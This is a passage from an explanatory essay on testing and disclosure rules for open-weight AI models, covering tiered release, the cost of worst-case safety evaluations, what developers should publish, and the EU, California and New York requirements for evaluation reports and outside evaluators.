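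They propose tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as credible evidence of safety allows. This is sensible for the most capable models, but much depends on what counts as credible. Requiring proof that no method will ever extract dangerous help would block nearly every release, whereas requiring a serious worst-case test with a threshold fixed in advance would not. gpt-oss passed such a test by OpenAI's standards.

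The cost of testing is a better objection. A small company or university can't easily hire biologists and spend a seven-figure sum attacking its own model. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most downloaded text models are about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all open-weight models would make little sense. Most small models could go through a cheap screening test, and government institutes could help test the few that score high. Relying on size is risky, though, because small models keep improving.

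### Checking results without publishing everything

A complete account of a worst-case test would include the dangerous questions, the model's best answers, and the training data and methods that produced those answers. Publishing all of that could give an attacker a ready-made way to retrain the model. But a one-line assurance like Meta's on Llama 3.1 is nearly useless because readers can't tell which version the company tested, how hard it tried to elicit dangerous capabilities, or how much uplift it would have called meaningful.

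Between these extremes, developers could safely state which version they tested, whether it still refused harmful requests, whether they fine-tuned it, how large a budget they used and what score they had set as the threshold. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies at least disclose whether a model exceeds their danger thresholds, and consider publishing the raw scores. These disclosures wouldn't let readers verify the scores, but would let them judge whether the test could support the developer's conclusion.

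Under the European code, a company must give the EU's AI Office its full report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The report must cover all the relevant results and how the company elicited them, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company can remove only what national security law requires. The public gets a summary, from which the company can remove trade secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

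Five samples may not reveal much about refusals. If a model refuses 20% of the attempts on a test, there is about a 33% chance that five samples will include no refusals (0.8⁵). With 30 samples, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should when a model scores low on a dangerous subject.

California and New York offer less assurance because their disclosure rules don't require developers to show an official the unredacted assessment before release. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator might check it later.

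The European code also protects outside evaluators who want to publish. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one the signatory can already treat as safe. A signatory can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 working days, but it can if publication would materially increase the risk. METR had less protection when it reviewed the gpt-oss study, because OpenAI had to approve its account of the review.

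Confidential review still requires the public to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. Companies choose their own outside evaluators before release, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be agreeable. A government body avoids that problem but needs staff who can recognise weak elicitation. Without them, it could receive a complete report on a badly run test and be unable to tell that the score was too low. When the code came out, its lead drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and changing the recruitment rules to attract technical experts.
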